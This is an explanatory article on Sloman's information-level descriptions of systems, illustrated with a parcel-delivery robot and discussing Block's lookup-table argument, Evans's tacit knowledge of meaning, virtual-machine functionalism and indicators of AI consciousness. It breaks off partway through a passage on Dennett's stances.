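# Information-level description: ascribing semantic contents to the components of a system

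## What an information-level description says

An information-level description of a system specifies its functional components, the information each one holds, and what each does with that information. It leaves open what the components are made of and how the information is physically carried. The term comes from Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and artificial intelligence researcher at the University of Birmingham. Sloman's *Semantics in an intelligent control system* (1994) treats a mind as a control system that modifies itself, and argues that old problems about the concept of mind need a theory of the architectures such systems can have.

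Engineers give information-level descriptions without having a name for them, as when someone explains that a lift stopped between floors because its controller had the wrong floor height. Such descriptions are philosophically interesting because they describe the inside of a system, as a wiring diagram does, but use the same vocabulary of meaning as ordinary talk of beliefs and wishes, in which states are about things and can be true or false.

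### A delivery robot

This example uses four components of a robot that carries parcels around an office building, along with a drive controller that turns its wheels.

| Component | What it holds | Role | What reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | The east door joins the main corridor to the annexe; room 12 is in the annexe; the charger is beside the lift | Fact | Planner |
| Battery monitor | The battery is at 18 per cent of full charge | Fact, renewed every second | Planner |
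| Goal store | Parcel 7 is in room 12 | Goal | Planner |
| Planner | Two possible routes; one chosen list of steps | Options under comparison; instructions | The planner itself (options); drive controller (instructions) |

Suppose a new parcel arrives. The planner reads the goal and the map, and finds a short route through the east door and a longer one by the lift. It estimates that the short route will use 9 per cent of a full charge and that the trip from room 12 to the charger will use another 12 per cent. The total is 21 per cent, but the battery has only 18 per cent left. So the planner schedules a visit to the charger before the delivery and passes the list of steps to the drive controller.

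That description already explains why a robot with a parcel for the annexe heads for the lift, and it uses only information-level terms. It would still hold if the map were a list of corridors, a grid of open and blocked cells, or the connection strengths of a neural network, and even if the map and the goal store shared one memory chip.

The contents in the table can fail to match the world in different ways. If a caretaker locks the east door for good, the map is false. If the sensor has aged and the battery is really at 11 per cent, the reading is inaccurate. If parcel 7 is still in the post room, the goal is unsatisfied, though there is nothing wrong with the goal itself. A voltage on a wire cannot be true, false or satisfied. Semantic content is whatever a state is about that makes these assessments possible. The harder question of what makes it correct to ascribe one content rather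 than another comes later.

Sloman also allows an information-level description of a subsystem, not just of a complete agent. The robot as a whole has information about its battery, but its map does not, because the map holds nothing about the battery and reads no component that does. Much of what a subsystem can have information about is the rest of the system. The planner, for example, has the charge level but no information about the voltage from which the monitor calculated it, so it cannot tell a failing sensor from a failing battery. In *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, Sloman (1996) develops this idea for mechanisms that monitor other mechanisms. Their environment is partly the agent's own architecture, and they may get only incomplete and misleading information about it, much as senior managers do in a large organisation.

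### Semantic information and two measures that leave it out

"Information" has technical senses that would make nonsense of the table, and Sloman sets them aside as syntactic.

In Claude Shannon's sense of information, the amount a message carries depends on how improbable the message was: a message with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. If a robot's battery monitor can report 128 levels and all are equally likely, each report carries 7 bits. A thermometer with 128 equally likely readings also delivers 7 bits per reading. If instead half of the monitor's reports are "full", each of those carries 1 bit, and a report that occurs once in 256 times carries 8. An engineer can use these figures to choose a cable, but they do not show whether a report is about a battery or the weather.

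Algorithmic information, which Andrey Kolmogorov and others defined in the 1960s, is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols. A map of a building laid out as a regular grid has little of it, because a short program can generate the grid, and a map of a rambling old hospital has more. Algorithmic information doesn't measure whether a map is accurate. A mirror image of the correct map of the robot's building has almost exactly the same amount as the original, but would send the robot into a wall.

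Sloman (1978) had made the complaint about Shannon long before, in *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*. Sloman grants that Shannon's theory matters to physics and electronic engineering but calls its use of the word "information" "utterly misleading", because the theory deals with probability and redundancy in signals and leaves out meaning. Sloman argues that understanding a sentence or a picture is a matter of interpretation, in which a person or program uses a great deal of background knowledge to map one class of structures, such as flat images, into another, such as solid scenes, and that the mathematical theory does not help explain such mappings. In later notes to the online edition, Sloman contrasts Shannon's concept with Jane Austen's, the everyday sense in which a character in a novel receives information about somebody and acts on it.

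The separation is a little less clean than the 1978 passage presents it. Shannon's framework includes mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and this does tie the monitor's reading to the state of the battery. But mutual information is not enough for content. It is symmetrical, so the battery carries as many bits about the reading as the reading carries about the battery, though only the reading is about anything. It is also a statistic over many readings, so it can't identify a particular reading as false.

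### Content and role

The table has separate columns for content and role, and the two vary independently. For example, "parcel 7 is in room 12" is a goal in the goal store, but a fact in a log of finished deliveries. The robot could also send the same content as a question to a camera over the door, or use it as the condition in a rule such as "when parcel 7 is in room 12, notify the recipient". Sloman distinguishes what a state is about (its semantics) from how the system uses it, which he calls "pragmatics", a term borrowed from linguistics.

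A description needs to include both the contents and their roles. If someone moves the content from the robot's goal store to its delivery log, the robot still has the same contents and wiring, but the parcel now stays in the post room forever because the planner compares the goals with the facts and finds no difference. A list of contents without roles would miss this change, while a list of roles without contents would show that the robot has a goal but not what the goal is.

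There is no agreed list of roles. Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, mentions information about what is the case, information about what to do or avoid, and control information, which when activated produces external behaviour, such as a blink, or internal behaviour, such as giving up on a problem. Control information fits the notion of content less easily than facts and goals do, because an instruction to give up on a problem is not true or false. One can ask only whether the system carried it out.

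Some contents are about the system's own activities. In the 1978 book, Sloman describes an intelligent system that needs both a catalogue of its resources and a "process-purpose index". The catalogue holds relatively lasting information about procedures, for instance that a certain chess strategy is good for gaining a certain kind of advantage. The index records which running process currently serves which purpose. Someone playing two games at once may be using the same strategy in both, and when one opponent makes an awkward move, the player has to drop it in that game and keep it in the other. The player needs the index for this because it has an entry for each use of the strategy, whereas the catalogue has only one entry for the strategy itself.

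The index also helps when the robot fulfils a purpose by chance. Suppose it goes to the post room for one purpose and, by being there, happens to fulfil another. A component that can read the index can then find the other processes started for the second purpose and cancel any that aren't still needed for something else. Without the index, the robot may later make a pointless second trip, even though nothing is wrong with its map, goals or battery reading.

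### Neutral about mechanism, committed to an architecture

An information-level description leaves the mechanism open, but it still constrains what goes on inside the system. Sloman's case of being undecided between A and B illustrates this.

The robot could end up motionless in a corridor, with the charger to the left and room 12 to the right, because of two opposing circuits. One drives the wheels left, harder as the battery runs down, and the other drives them right while there is a parcel on board. At some level of charge they cancel. This robot is stuck but not undecided, because nothing in it holds either destination as an option. To be undecided, a system must be able to hold two options at the same time, as candidates rather than as plans it has adopted. It must also have a process that could choose between them but has not yet done so.

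Those are demands on architecture. Sloman makes the same distinction in the 1996 paper between reactive and deliberative systems. In a reactive system, opposing tendencies can counterbalance one another, but the system cannot construct representations of alternative actions, evaluate them and choose one before acting. A deliberative system can, which requires a memory where it can build temporary structures, often several at once to compare them. The distinction does not depend on the machinery, since neural networks, condition-action rules and fixed circuits can all make up a reactive system.

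By "architecture" Sloman means the large-scale division of a system by function, as in the architecture of a large organisation, rather than the layout of a chip. A few years later he defines it by the number and types of interacting components and by what they contribute to the capabilities of the whole. Descriptions presuppose architectures, so a description does not apply to a system that lacks the architecture it presupposes. In the 2002 paper, he points out that it makes no sense to ask what levels of file protection a computer provides if it has no file manager. Likewise, "indecisive" does not apply to the robot with two opposed circuits, because the robot lacks the parts that the concept requires.

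All this assumes that the system divides into components that someone could find and state, which may not be true. Sloman notes that researchers who evolve neural networks to control robots sometimes get networks that work but that nobody can understand, and that the tasks a system faces may be so entangled that no clean division of labour would serve them. He replies that a design that is unintelligible at one level may have important features that show up at a higher one, once people have developed the right concepts. An argument this general cannot guarantee that a tidy table like the robot's exists for any particular system, such as an evolved network or a brain.

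### Virtual machines and the layers beneath them

Maps, goals and options exist at the level of a virtual machine, a working system that has abstract parts and operations and runs on a physical machine. Sloman uses the layers of a word processor to explain how the virtual and physical machines are related.

A word processor's user works with characters, words, paragraphs and pages, through operations such as inserting, deleting and searching. A program implements these with strings, arrays and pointers. A compiler turns the program into instructions that work on bit patterns at numbered addresses in memory. Transistors switching between voltages implement the bit patterns, and beneath the transistors are electrons in silicon. Each layer has its own parts and regularities, and a person can know one layer thoroughly while knowing almost nothing about the others. For example, a typist knows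 that deleting a paragraph shortens the document, but an electronics engineer may be unable to identify that deletion from the voltages.

The parts at one layer need not correspond to the parts at the next. When a user inserts a word in the middle of a page, everything after it moves along the page, but perhaps nothing moves in memory, because many editors put the new word in spare space and change a few pointers. Two words that are adjacent on the screen may then be far apart in memory, and the operating system may move either of them while the user types. Sloman adds in the 2002 paper that the same sequence of bit operations can implement quite different virtual-machine processes, depending on the context. He suggests that this could make the search for neural correlates of consciousness nonsensical. The computing cases don't support going that far. They show that a simple mapping between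 layers is not guaranteed, but only research on brains can settle whether brains have one.

The concepts of one layer also cannot be defined in terms of those of the next. Sloman's example is "checkmate", which nobody can define in the vocabulary of physics, and the rules of chess could change while physics stayed the same. For similar reasons, he objects to "physical symbol system", the phrase the AI pioneer Allen Newell used for computational models of mind. Hardly any of the symbols of interest are physical objects, so "physically implemented symbol systems" would be more accurate.

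There can be more layers than a program and a machine. A computer with a compiler in it is in effect a new machine, as Sloman observed in 1978, and someone can program that machine to support another. The layers need not form a stack, since two processes may each be part of the machinery on which the other runs.

The abstract of Sloman's 1994 paper distinguishes a mind's hierarchy of levels of control from "a different hierarchy of levels of implementation". The two are easy to confuse. In the robot, the planner controls the drive controller by sending it steps, but both are components of the same virtual machine and neither implements the other. The planner is implemented by program code and, below that, a chip. One can trace a command from the planner to the wheels without moving to a different layer of implementation.

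In the 2002 paper, Sloman argues that a state with content about the outside world is implemented partly in the environment, because what it refers to depends partly on the agent's spatial and causal relations to the thing in question. A true belief about a distant object can become false without the agent's knowing. For example, the robot's map became false when the caretaker locked the east door, though nothing inside the robot changed. Saying that information states are "implemented in the hardware" is therefore convenient shorthand, and it is more accurate for the planner's step counter than for its map.

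### Two numbers, four facts

Even within the machine, separate items of information need not be stored in separate places. Sloman gives the example of a chess program in which two numbers encode four facts. The position of a single piece is enough to show how this can happen.

Suppose a chess program numbers the files (columns) and ranks (rows) of the board from 1 to 8, and stores the position of a bishop on file 5, rank 4 as the pair (5, 4). The program then has the bishop's file and rank. It also has the bishop's two diagonals, because squares on a diagonal running one way share the same sum of file and rank, here 9, and squares on a diagonal running the other way share the same difference, here 1. A component that works out what the bishop attacks can use the diagonals as readily as another component uses the file, even though no separate location in memory holds the diagonals.

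The file and the rank are no more present in the program than the diagonals are, even though only the file and the rank have their own memory cells. A programmer could as well have stored their sum and difference, the pair (9, 1). The diagonals would then have their own memory cells, and the program would compute the file as half of 9 + 1 and the rank as half of 9 − 1. The four facts are the same under both schemes, and so is every move the program makes. An information-level description lists all four facts and does not specify which scheme the program uses.

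The choice of scheme does matter when something breaks. If a fault changes the second stored number, the program under the first scheme loses the correct rank and both diagonals but keeps the file. Under the other scheme, it loses the file, the rank and one diagonal and keeps only the other diagonal. An investigator who damaged one cell would therefore see several pieces of information disappear together, and would be mistaken to infer that they were a single piece or that the cell stored any one of them.

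Components can overlap in the same way as facts. Sloman writes in the 1978 book that the resources catalogue "need not be physically separate" from the store of resources it indexes, and may be partly implicit in how the store is organised. Similarly, a library whose books are shelved by subject has a kind of subject index that can't be separated from the books. Sloman points out in 2002 that two components of a virtual machine can even contain each other, as no two physical objects could. The separate rows for the map and the goal store in the robot's table mean that the two contribute differently to what the robot does, whether or not they can be physically separated.

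### How the idea developed

Much of this predates the phrase "information level". The 1978 book sketches a whole mind as a set of components: a store of resources and its catalogue, a base of motives, the process-purpose index, monitors that check for relevant changes, and a central administrator that selects purposes to act on. Sloman specifies each component by the information it has to hold and how the rest of the system uses that information. In "The mind as a control system" (1993), he moved away from calling the mind a computation, a word he thought ambiguous and too closely tied to algorithms. He instead described the mind as many interacting control loops with many coexisting information states. He also conjectured that getting the architecture right matters more than the choice between symbolic and neural mechanisms. The 1994 paper combined this account with an analysis of semantic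 information.

Some terms now associated with the idea come from later texts. In 2002 Sloman used "virtual machine functionalism" for the view that mental states are states of a virtual machine, most of whose functions never show in outward behaviour. In retrospective notes to the 1978 book, he calls his approach the "designer stance" to contrast it with two better-known proposals, Daniel Dennett's intentional stance and Newell's knowledge level, which both assume that the system is rational.

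## What behaviour alone leaves undecided

A robot stuck between two opposed circuits and a robot comparing two routes can both stand motionless in the same corridor, and someone watching for a minute could not tell them apart. Watching for longer would help, because the stuck robot starts to creep towards the charger as its battery drains, whereas the other may stay put until it has finished comparing. A complete behavioural description would include every such difference, because it covers what a system would do after any sequence of inputs as well as what it actually does. Whether it would also determine the information-level description is a further question. If it did, talk of maps, goals and options would be shorthand for patterns in behaviour.

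Three arguments are meant to show that a system's behaviour alone does not settle which semantic contents its components have. They concern a machine that looks up its replies in a table, different ways of knowing a tiny language, and internal processes with no effect on output, and they prove rather different things.

### The lookup table

Sloman argues in the 1994 paper that a large enough lookup table could, for a limited time, produce the same behaviour as a system with beliefs and goals, without any of that system's internal organisation. Ned Block had already worked out a version of this argument in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

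Block argues against a definition of intelligence that grew out of the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. The original test depends too much on the judge. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about 200 lines long, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father", yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore drops the judge and, on the behaviourist's behalf, defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

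This definition avoids the older objections to behaviourism. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach had pointed out that no desire leads to a fixed behaviour, because what people do also depends on what they believe. Someone who wants an ice cream won't take one if they think it is made of axle grease. Hilary Putnam had imagined people who are in pain but never show it. Applied to intelligence, such cases show only that someone can be intelligent without acting that way. Block wanted a case where something behaves exactly as an intelligent being would but has no intelligence. This is harder to imagine, because anything that could pretend perfectly to be intelligent would seem to need intelligence to do it.

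Block describes a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a list. A large team of programmers writes down every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one party's contributions are all sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine picks at random one of the conversations that begin with A and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins A, B, C and types its fourth sentence. The machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, yet Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies comes from the programmers. The machine would be no cleverer if a cosmic accident had produced the list, because its processing would still be of the most elementary kind. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent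 depends partly on the information processing behind it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

That verdict rests on an intuition about the word "intelligent" that some people may not share. The same construction shows that systems can behave identically but have different information-level descriptions, and this doesn't depend on that intuition. Suppose a copy of the delivery robot has a table in place of its map, goal store and planner. Each row pairs one possible history of sensor readings and messages with one command to the wheels, and the two robots move identically. In the original, a single item in the map records that the east door joins the corridor to the annexe, and the planner uses that item for every trip through the door. The copy has no such item, so an engineer who wanted the copy to treat the door as permanently locked would have to find and rewrite every row that would have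 sent it through.

The chess program had the bishop's diagonals implicitly, since no memory cell held them but a component worked them out and used them. The table robot does not have the map in this way, because it reads one row at each step and never combines rows. A mathematician with the whole table could work out where the east door leads, but no component of the robot does.

### A table too big to build

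The list would be absurdly long. Block borrows an estimate by the psychologist George Miller and colleagues that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposes ("utterly arbitrarily") that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences in an hour. The number of possible strings is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

That is an upper limit, since many strings of meaningful sentences are not sensible conversations, but the number could be far smaller and still exceed the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Six sentences already give 10⁹⁰ strings, so at 36 seconds a sentence, the strings outnumber the atoms in less than four minutes of conversation.

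Block also describes a smaller machine, which stores a tree with a single reply to each thing the judge might say. The number of possibilities then depends only on the judge's 50 remarks, but this only cuts the total to (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰. He suggests limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. If that left only 10⁹ meaningful sentences, the tree would still need 10⁴⁵⁰ replies.

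One can reasonably doubt that an impossible machine proves anything about real minds. Block answers that the behaviourist was analysing a concept, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute an analysis. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one. The machine also counts against behaviourism offered as a law of psychology. It cannot be built because physics limits how much information fits into a given space. In a universe where matter was infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a head, and human psychology could be just as it is here. The supposed law would then be false in a world with our psychology, so it cannot be one of the laws of our psychology.

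Daniel Dennett suggested repairing the behaviourist's account by defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion, the multiplying of possibilities that makes the table so big. Block replies that this gives up the behaviourist's position, because it puts a condition on how the system works inside. The behaviourist faces a similar problem when appealing to conversations of unlimited length, which no fixed table could sustain. People could not sustain them either, because they die, so the behaviourist has to say that people could go on for ever if they had endless memory and never got bored. But this assumes that memory can be separated from language processing and from motivation, which is a claim about components and might be false.

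Block also describes a machine that avoids the explosion. It computes the paths of all the particles in someone's body and makes a robot do whatever that person would have done. He thinks this machine "arguably" lacks intelligence too, but admits that his case is incomplete. His case is even weaker at the information level, because the simulated particles might be a lower layer on which the person's own virtual machine runs, just as bit patterns are a layer beneath a word processor. This reply doesn't work for the table, because finding a row and reading out its entry involves too few steps to correspond to a person's remembering, comparing and deciding.

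The table shows that behaviour does not logically fix the information-level description, but it is a much weaker reason to distrust behaviour as evidence. Since nobody can build the table, a real system that converses sensibly for an hour must use the same stored information in a vast number of different conversations. We can infer this reuse from behaviour and a little physics, but we cannot infer from them which information the system stores or what each component does.

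Block's Martians illustrate this gap, and nothing about them is impossible. Nobody can tell them from humans by their behaviour, but psychologists find that their minds work as if a designer had made different engineering choices. For example, one design for drawing conclusions from English sentences applies rules written for English. Another translates the sentences into an artificial language that displays their logical form, which allows simpler rules. Only the second design has a component that holds information about how English sentences map onto logical forms. Block thinks it would be chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent because of such differences, and an information-level description doesn't imply that they are unintelligent.

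Most cases in which behaviour misleads people are more ordinary. Block describes a man, Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He needs no information about chess strategy, only the latest move on each board. If one grandmaster left, Jones could no longer play well, so he behaves like a chess genius only in the circumstances that anyone has tried.

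### A language of 100 sentences

Gareth Evans, a philosopher at Oxford, found a case small enough to write out. In "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), he describes a language with ten names and ten predicates, and so 100 sentences. The name *a* stands for John and *b* for Harry, while the predicate *F* means bald and *G* means happy, so the sentence *Fa* means that John is bald. A blog post on the debate that followed, *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), compares three theories that assign the same meanings to all 100 sentences:

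- The list theory has 100 axioms, one for each sentence, such as "*Fa* is true if and only if John is bald".
- The rule theory has 21 axioms. Ten are for names ("*a* refers to John"), ten are for predicates ("*F* applies to bald things"), and one is a rule: a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to what its name refers to.
- The merged theory has 20 axioms. It keeps the ten for names, but builds the rule into each predicate ("*F* with a name is true if and only if what the name refers to is bald").

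Someone who has mastered the whole language will use it in the same way whichever theory matches how their knowledge is organised. Evans proposed that knowing one of these theories tacitly means having a separate disposition for each expression that has its own axiom. Crispin Wright (1986) explains in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* that, on this proposal, a satisfactory theory must match the causal structure of the physical states that make up those dispositions. That structure becomes apparent when the speaker's knowledge changes.

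The two theories differ in what they predict about learning. Suppose a speaker knows all ten names and every predicate except *F*, and a friend explains that *Fa* means that John is bald. If the rule theory fits the speaker, they can work out what *F* contributes and so understand the other nine sentences with *F*. If the list theory fits, they have learned only *Fa* and must be taught the other nine separately.

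The same pattern holds for loss of understanding. Suppose a fully competent speaker has a small stroke and can no longer understand *Fa*. A speaker with a list may still understand the other 99 sentences. For a speaker with the rule theory, the damage must have affected *a*, *F* or the rule. If it affected *a*, the speaker loses all ten sentences about John and keeps the other 90.

Martin Davies added revision in a 1987 paper whose subtitle asks whether a 5 per cent difference can matter, meaning the difference between 21 axioms and 20. If a speaker discovers that *F* really means bearded, ten sentences change under both the rule theory and the merged theory, so this discovery does not distinguish them. But suppose the speaker discovers from *Fa* that sentences in this language describe how things were yesterday. Under the rule theory, one correction to the rule changes all 100 sentences.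 The merged theory has no separate rule to correct, so the speaker changes the axiom for *F*, which corrects ten sentences, and goes on misunderstanding the sentences with *G*.

Davies also showed that evidence from loss can mislead. A speaker might store the list theory in a grid of ten rows and ten columns, with one sentence in each cell. Each cell needs two nutrients, one supplied along its row and the other down its column. If the supply to John's row fails, all ten sentences about John disappear together, as if the speaker had lost an axiom for *a*, even though this speaker has no such axiom. Damaging a memory cell in the chess program with two stored numbers could mislead an investigator in the same way.

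Davies thinks the nutrient supply is not sensitive to the information in the cells, since its failure would starve a cell that held information about the weather just as readily. Revision does depend on the information, and it identifies the speaker with the grid. When that speaker learns that *Fa* means that John is bearded, they change one cell and still take *Fb* to mean that Harry is bald.

The blog post asks why revision could not have an equivalent of the nutrients, which would spread changes from cell to cell without using information. Such an arrangement would be hard to design. When the cell for *Fa* changes from "John is bald" to "John is bearded", it would have to change the cell for *Fb* to "Harry is bearded", keeping Harry and replacing only the baldness. It would also have to do this for meanings nobody had foreseen. A mechanism that did this would be separating the predicate's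 contribution from the name's and recombining them, which is just what the rule theory describes. The worry therefore has less force for revision than for loss, though Davies still has to explain what makes a process informational as well as causal.

Whether to call any of this knowledge is a separate dispute. Evans denied that such states are beliefs. A person who believes that a substance is poisonous can use the belief to avoid it, to protect a family, or to build up a tolerance with small doses. The axiom for *a* helps only with sentences that contain *a*, and Evans calls such states "inferentially insulated" from the rest of a speaker's thoughts. The blog post concludes that they are not knowledge of any kind. That conclusion is compatible with an information-level description, which may ascribe a content to a subsystem alone, as with the voltage in the robot's battery monitor.

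Wright's more troublesome complaint is that a match between theory and causal structure might show only that the speaker is sensitive to syntax, the form of the signs, and not to their meanings. The philosopher Alexander Miller replied that if a theory must yield the right meanings to be satisfactory, it is a theory of meaning. This is a fair point about theories, but it does not establish that the speaker's internal states have contents. Evans's language helps to decide how a speaker's information is organised once there is reason to think that the speaker has any information.

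### Processes that never reach the output

A system can also have more going on inside than its behaviour reveals. In the 2002 paper, Sloman explains that speech and movement can convey only a limited amount at a time, and that most internal processes have no direct connection to the outside. The robot follows one route whether its planner compared two or two hundred. Sloman thinks this defeats every analysis of mental concepts in terms of inputs and outputs, including some that are called functionalist.

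Functionalists identify a mental state by its causal role: what causes it, how it affects other states, and what behaviour it helps to produce. In *Virtual Machines and Consciousness* (2003), Sloman and Ron Chrisley, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, defend a version that Sloman had already called virtual machine functionalism. On their view, a mind has many states at once, which belong to different components, interact, and change at different speeds. They contrast this with a functionalism that allows a system only one indivisible state at a time.

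The simplest functionalist theories do have that form. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), describes a version that identifies mental states with the total states of a Turing machine, an idealised computer. A "machine table" defines those states by giving the output and next state for each combination of state and input.

Suppose the robot keeps track of ten yes-or-no facts, one of which is whether the east door is open. A description by components has ten items, one for each fact. A machine table lists total states instead, of which there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024. It has no item for the east door being open, which is only a feature that 512 of those states share. When the robot finds the door locked, one item changes in the description by components. The machine table, a larger version of Evans's list theory, needs 512 separate entries for the same discovery, one for each state in which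 the door was open.

Few functionalists would now defend the one-state version. David Lewis, for example, defined mental states together by their relations to one another, and on his account a person can be in many at once. Sloman and Chrisley's more distinctive claim is that some states may have no connection to behaviour at all.

Suppose that while the robot is parked at its charger, the planner invents deliveries, works out routes for them from the map, and then erases the results before any later decision can draw on them. These plans have contents, because the planner reads the map in the same way as for real deliveries, and if the map is wrong about the east door, the imaginary routes are wrong too. But a robot whose planner shut down at the charger would make the same deliveries by the same routes. The planning might slow the charging slightly, but this would show only that something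 was using power.

The robot's makers could easily detect the idle planning by reading the program, copying the planner's memory before it erases the results, or connecting the planner to a screen that shows the routes. The screen turns a hidden process into visible behaviour, and if connecting it does not disturb the planner, it is reasonable to conclude that the same process went on before the screen was there.

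Nobody has the program for a brain, so a researcher would have to find out what internal activity accompanies planning when it does affect behaviour, and then look for the same activity at rest. That inference is only as good as the evidence that the activity has the same content in both settings, and it becomes weaker as the process has fewer connections to the rest of the system. The idle planner shares a map with the working robot. If a process took nothing from the senses, shared no stored information with other components and affected none of them, an investigator would have no basis for saying that its patterns were about routes rather than chess positions, or about anything at all. The argument from hidden states is therefore most convincing for states that are cut off from the output but still connected to the senses or to other components.

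### The behaviourist's reply

A behaviourist can fairly object that the speakers of Evans's language never behaved alike. After the same lesson, one speaker understands ten new sentences and another understands one. The lesson is an input and what the speaker says afterwards is an output, so a behavioural description that covers long enough histories already includes the difference. The same is true of revision. Evans's speakers behave alike in everyday conversation but differ in some of their dispositions.

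Breakdown is a harder case for the behaviourist. A stroke is not an input that the speaker responds to, as a remark is, and we cannot say what the speaker would do after losing the component that holds the meaning of *a* without mentioning that component. Block offers the behaviourist a partial answer. A capacity, unlike a simple disposition, may involve conditionals of the form "if this internal state and this input occur, then that output follows", and the behaviourist can describe the internal state in physiological terms. The behaviourist may therefore say that if certain cells die, the speaker loses the use of ten sentences. But a list of such conditionals for every possible injury would describe much of the speaker's internal organisation.

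Systems can also match on learning and still differ inside, and with a language this small the table becomes possible. Suppose each lesson teaches one word, so that there are 20 possible lessons and 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of words that a learner might have been taught. A table with an entry for each combination and each of the 100 sentences has about 105 million entries, which would fit on a phone. One machine uses this table. It records the lessons so far and looks up whether to give the meaning of a sentence or to answer that it does not understand. A second machine stores the meaning of each word it learns and combines them by the rule. If these lessons and questions are the only inputs that either machine accepts, the two give the same answers after every possible history.

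Their information-level descriptions still differ. The rule machine stores one item about John, which it uses in ten sentences, so corrupting that item would spoil all ten. The table machine stores information about John in millions of separate entries. Corrupting one of them would spoil one sentence, and only for learners who had been through one particular combination of lessons.

This remaining difference matters to anyone who has to repair one of the machines, extend it to an eleventh name or predict its errors as its memory fails, although a behaviourist could dismiss it because nobody who talked to the machines would notice it. This argument from a small language is better than the one from Block's enormous table because it does not depend on an impossible machine or on intuitions about intelligence. Still, an investigator who cannot open a system can learn a good deal about its organisation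 by looking beyond everyday performance to how it learns, what it gets wrong and, as with brain damage, how it breaks down.

### Judging whether a system is conscious

The gap between behaviour and internal organisation matters much more when people ask whether a creature or a machine is conscious. Sloman gives the example of a foetus that winces. The wince might express pain or be only a physiological reaction, and research cannot settle which while people disagree about what evidence is relevant. Sloman attributes part of the difficulty to the concept of consciousness, which refers to a large and ill-defined cluster of capabilities. Different architectures support different parts of the cluster, and awareness in a flea is very different from awareness in the chimpanzee it bites.

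In the 2003 paper, Sloman and Chrisley also try to explain why people believe in private qualities of experience, such as the way red looks to a particular person. A robot might have a component that monitors its visual processing and sorts the states it finds into categories that it develops for itself. What each category covers would depend on that robot's own sorting mechanism, so a robot with a different history could not compare its categories with the first robot's. Each robot might come to say that it has inner states it cannot fully explain to anyone else. A lookup table could print the same descriptions, but it would have no monitor and no inner states to describe. On this view, whether a system has experiences depends on its virtual machine, and what it says about itself is at best evidence of this.

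The usual objection is that this explains the talk about experience but not the experience itself. Even a full account of what a system's states do seems to leave open why there is anything it is like to be in them, a difficulty David Chalmers called "the hard problem of consciousness". Block had earlier described a robot controlled by an army of people, each doing the job of one square in a machine table that describes a person. The robot is functionally equivalent to the person, yet many people find it incredible that it feels anything. William Lycan replied that if you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood in someone's sensory cortex, the molecules bouncing around you would not look like an experience either. Block accepts that this alters one's intuitions, but he answers with a variant in which one person does the whole job, so no crowd distracts anyone from the robot as a whole.

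Sloman and Chrisley could say that an army working through a table of total states has the wrong organisation, since it has no separate components that exist together and monitor one another. That would answer the doubt about this army, but someone could reorganise the people into such components and raise the doubt again. Block holds that behaviour is not enough for intelligence, because internal processing matters. He also doubts that even the right functional organisation is enough for experience. One can accept his claim about behaviour and still reject his doubt about function, or suspend judgement on it.

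Research on possible consciousness in AI systems relies on the claim that behaviour alone doesn't settle what happens inside a system. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, 2023) proposes judging AI systems mainly by how they work inside, because developers can train a system to mimic human behaviour. A language model trained on human writing may describe feelings convincingly because people do, whether or not it has any. The paper draws 14 "indicator properties" from several scientific theories of consciousness. For instance, global workspace theory holds that a content becomes conscious when a central store of limited capacity makes it available throughout the brain. Its indicators include several specialised subsystems that work in parallel, a workspace with limited capacity, and the broadcast of the workspace's contents to all the subsystems.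 The paper found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators. Butlin, Long and a partly different group defended the same method in *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems* (2025).

These indicators are largely information-level claims, since they specify components and which of them can use which contents. They count as evidence of consciousness only if performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, which Butlin, Long and colleagues adopt as a working hypothesis. Anyone persuaded by Block's army example will think a system could have all 14 indicators and feel nothing. Even if the hypothesis is true, an assessor must first find out whether a system has a workspace, which can be difficult in a trained neural network because most of its internal organisation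 came from training rather than from a designer.

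## How it differs from treating the whole system as a rational agent

Someone who knows nothing about a system's internal organisation can still predict much of what it will do by assuming that it is rational. A visitor who has never seen inside the delivery robot can guess that it wants to get parcel 7 to room 12 and believes that the east door is open, and so expect it to head for that door. The visitor ascribes the wish and the belief to the whole robot, and has to assume that it will act sensibly on them. An information-level description of the robot mentions the same parcel, room and door, but it ascribes contents to components and specifies what each component does with them, whether or not that is sensible.

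Daniel Dennett and Allen Newell each turned the visitor's method into a theory, and the information level is easy to mistake for either theory. Other writers, like Sloman, assign contents to a system's parts, but they differ from him about what the parts are and what standards the parts have to meet.

### Dennett's three stances

The American philosopher Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. He introduced the terms for them in an essay on free will, as he recalls in his foreword to Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard's *Content and Consciousness Revisited* (2015).

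- Someone who takes the physical stance predicts from a thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics.
- Someone who takes the design stance ignores most of the physics and assumes that the thing will do what it is designed to do. Most people predict alarm clocks this way, without knowing whether there is a spring or a battery inside.
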